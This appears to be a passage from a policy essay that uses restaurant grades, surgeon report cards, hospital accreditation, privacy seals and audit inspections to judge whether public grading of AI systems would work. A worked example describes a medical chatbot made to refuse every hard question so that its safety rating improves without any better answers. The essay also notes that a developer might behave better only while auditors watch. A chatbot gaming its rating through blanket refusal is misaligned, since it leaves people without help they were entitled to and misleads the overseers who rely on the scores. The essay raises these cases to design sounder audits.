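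That leaves the health benefit unproven rather than disproved, and Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The evidence from New York City is more encouraging. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) found that after the city introduced grades, its salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. But this study also compares one city with its surroundings, so a local outbreak or a change in the food supply could mislead researchers again.

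AI developers' published scores could improve in the same way without anyone being safer. To check whether people were safer, researchers would need a separate record of harm, such as the incident reports that Illinois will collect, starting several years before the scores were first published.

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In December 1990 New York began publishing the death rates of heart-bypass patients at each hospital, and two years later it added the rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing similar report cards in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were. Deaths among New York's bypass patients fell, and several researchers attributed much of the decline to the report cards.

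*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether surgeons were simply choosing healthier patients. Bypass surgery is usually planned, so surgeons can decline risky cases, but heart attacks are emergencies, and hospitals can't easily choose which patients arrive. The study therefore included about 1.8 million elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery, and compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

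The report cards shifted bypass surgery toward healthier patients. Bypass patients' hospital spending in the year before surgery, a rough measure of illness, fell by 4% to 5% relative to other states, while heart-attack patients as a whole showed no such fall. Surgeons did more bypasses, but all the extra operations went to healthier patients, who gained little from them. Among sicker patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from a base of 5.5%. Costs also rose.

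Surgeons know things about their patients that statistical adjustments miss, and they can improve their published death rates faster by turning away riskier patients than by operating better. They also do so few operations that a couple of unlucky deaths can ruin a rating. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier patients.

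The report cards had some benefits. More of the sickest heart-attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better at treating them. Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues, in *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?*, found that poorly rated surgeons in Pennsylvania lost patients, though hospitals' ratings did not affect how many patients the hospitals treated. Dranove and colleagues studied at most the first four years of the report cards, and acknowledge that the long-run effects could be good.

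The developer of a medical chatbot could improve its rating in much the same way. Suppose the chatbot answers 0.1% of 900 easy questions dangerously and 5% of 100 hard ones, for an overall rate of 0.59%. If the developer makes it refuse every hard question, the rate of dangerous answers falls to 0.1%, even though none of its answers has improved. That may be good for patients who can see a doctor instead, but bad for those who can't. An auditor should therefore also publish the refusal rate and, like Dranove and colleagues, keep counting the people the chatbot turned away.

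### Hospitals that pay to be accredited

American hospitals must pass an inspection to receive payment from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. About three-quarters pay a private accrediting organization, usually the Joint Commission, to inspect them, and state agencies review the rest. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-reviewed ones, using 4.2 million admissions of people aged 65 and over and adjusting for differences in patients and hospitals.

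| Outcome | Accredited | State-reviewed | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% | No |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% | No |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% | Yes |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% | No |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 | Yes |

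Both groups had been inspected, so this doesn't show that inspection is useless. A US government summary of the study suggests that the two kinds of review may have become similar. But patients could learn very little from accreditation about their chances of surviving. One likely reason is that inspectors look mainly at facilities, staff and procedures, and less at what happens to patients. Illinois's auditors could have the same problem, since they won't have to measure how often models fail.

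Pellegrini (2019) defends accreditation, noting that 135 of 170 published studies favoured it or similar certification, and argues that researchers should measure the outcomes it is designed to improve. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021), a review, also found more favourable results than unfavourable ones. Of 24 studies of patients' outcomes, 15 reported a benefit and five found none. But these counts give weak studies the same weight as strong ones, and well-run hospitals may be more likely to seek accreditation. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) tracked hospitals before and after accreditation. It found no significant improvement overall, and some signs that deaths had increased.

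Inspections can improve outcomes while they last. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) covers Joint Commission visits to 1,984 hospitals. Patients admitted during an inspection were less likely to die within 30 days than those admitted in the three weeks before or after it. Mortality returned to its earlier level after the inspectors left.

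An AI developer could also be unusually careful while auditors are in the building, perhaps by having more staff watch for misuse. Auditors could guard against this by examining records from randomly chosen weeks when they weren't there.

### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices and let sites that qualified display its seal. *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) argues that the company awarded the seal without substantially checking whether sites deserved trust. Edelman tested the seal against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that assessed websites' safety. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, also by Edelman, reports that in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

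A visitor who chose a site for its seal would therefore have more than doubled the risk of picking a bad one. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which a seal that is easy to earn mostly attracts sites that need it to seem trustworthy.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's finding. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a bad site can improve and still be worse than average. However, SiteAdvisor's ratings didn't directly test sites against TRUSTe's privacy standards, and Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Still, most visitors probably didn't distinguish between a private site and a safe one.

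AI certification labels could easily have the same problem. In the experiments on trust, people relied on labels without knowing what a product had done to earn them, which would make a label that is easy to earn attractive to a careless developer. Researchers could check for this with Edelman's method by running the same safety test on a sample of certified and uncertified AI products and publishing which group failed more often.

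### Publishing what inspectors find about auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the US, uses publication partly as a threat. Its public reports describe faults in individual audits without naming the clients. Under the 2002 law that created the board, it can publish its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls only if the firm doesn't fix the problems within 12 months.

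*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares two groups of foreign auditors of US-listed companies: those the board could inspect, and those it couldn't because foreign governments kept its inspectors out. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. This supports inspection, but the comparison can't separate the effect of publishing the results from the effect of being inspected.

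Customers seem to have played little part. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that clients did not appear to treat the board's reports as useful signals of audit quality. A company choosing its own auditor may not want the strictest one anyway, as with Gujarat's factories.

A similar rule could suit AI. Security researchers already give vendors time to fix a flaw before publishing it. But AI models change so often that 12 months would be far too long for most faults.

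### How much does AI resemble a restaurant?

Los Angeles had several advantages that help explain why its grades changed behaviour, even if they didn't measurably improve health. AI has some of the same advantages.

| Condition | Los Angeles restaurants | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| A measure that is hard to game | Fixed deductions for each fault, though inspectors could be lenient | Possible with confidential questions; much harder for judgements about safeguards |
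| A simple result | A letter in the window | Usually a long report, often with mixed conclusions |
| Customers who can switch | Another restaurant is usually nearby | Easy for someone using a chatbot, harder for a hospital, and almost impossible for a job applicant |
| Repeated inspection | Two or three unannounced visits a year | Mostly occasional and by arrangement |
| A penalty for failing | Lost revenue, and closure after two scores in a row below 60 | Mainly bad publicity |

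Ordinary consumer products come closest to meeting these conditions. An auditor could test several chatbots on the same medical questions every few months and publish a grade for each. A single grade for everything a chatbot does would be much less useful. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) quotes a similar warning from Phillip Leslie about grading health insurers. Some customers want the cheapest insurer and others the best, and insurers might work towards the grade even if its criteria were poor. A law firm and a hospital would also want different things from a chatbot, so each would need a grade for its own use.

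Restaurant grades also work because diners can protect themselves from food poisoning by avoiding dirty kitchens. But if criminals use an AI model to attack a power grid, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers, and the customers may be happy with the product. Market pressure is therefore a poor defence against the catastrophic risks that frontier audits mostly examine. For those risks, the developer needs to fear a regulator, as Gujarat's worst polluters did.

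### Can a published grade keep up with AI?

A sceptic could object that all these comparisons are too generous, because AI changes far faster than a restaurant or a hospital. A bypass surgeon's record from last year is some guide to this year's operations, but a chatbot's may describe a model that the company has since withdrawn, and the current model may have new abilities that nobody has tested.

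But restaurants are less stable than this suggests. A kitchen can be spotless on Tuesday and have a broken refrigerator by Friday. Los Angeles dealt with this by inspecting often, about 75,000 times in 2003. Each restaurant got an unannounced visit every four to six months, which isn't much longer than the time between major AI models, if the estimate of 110 days is right. Repeating a test is also cheaper in AI, because a computer can send 1,000 new questions to each version of a chatbot without anyone visiting the company.

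The reply works for narrow tests that a computer can grade. It works less well for deeper audits that take months, because the developer may replace the model before the auditor finishes. Frequent testing also uses up confidential questions, so someone has to keep writing new ones. Unless the new questions are equally difficult, a change in the grade might only reflect a change in the test.

A sensible compromise would be to publish two results that expire at different times. The model's grade would expire after any important change, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for audit findings. The assessment of the company's governance could remain valid until the yearly review that Gomez and colleagues propose. The hospital evidence is a reason not to treat the governance assessment as a substitute for the model's grade.
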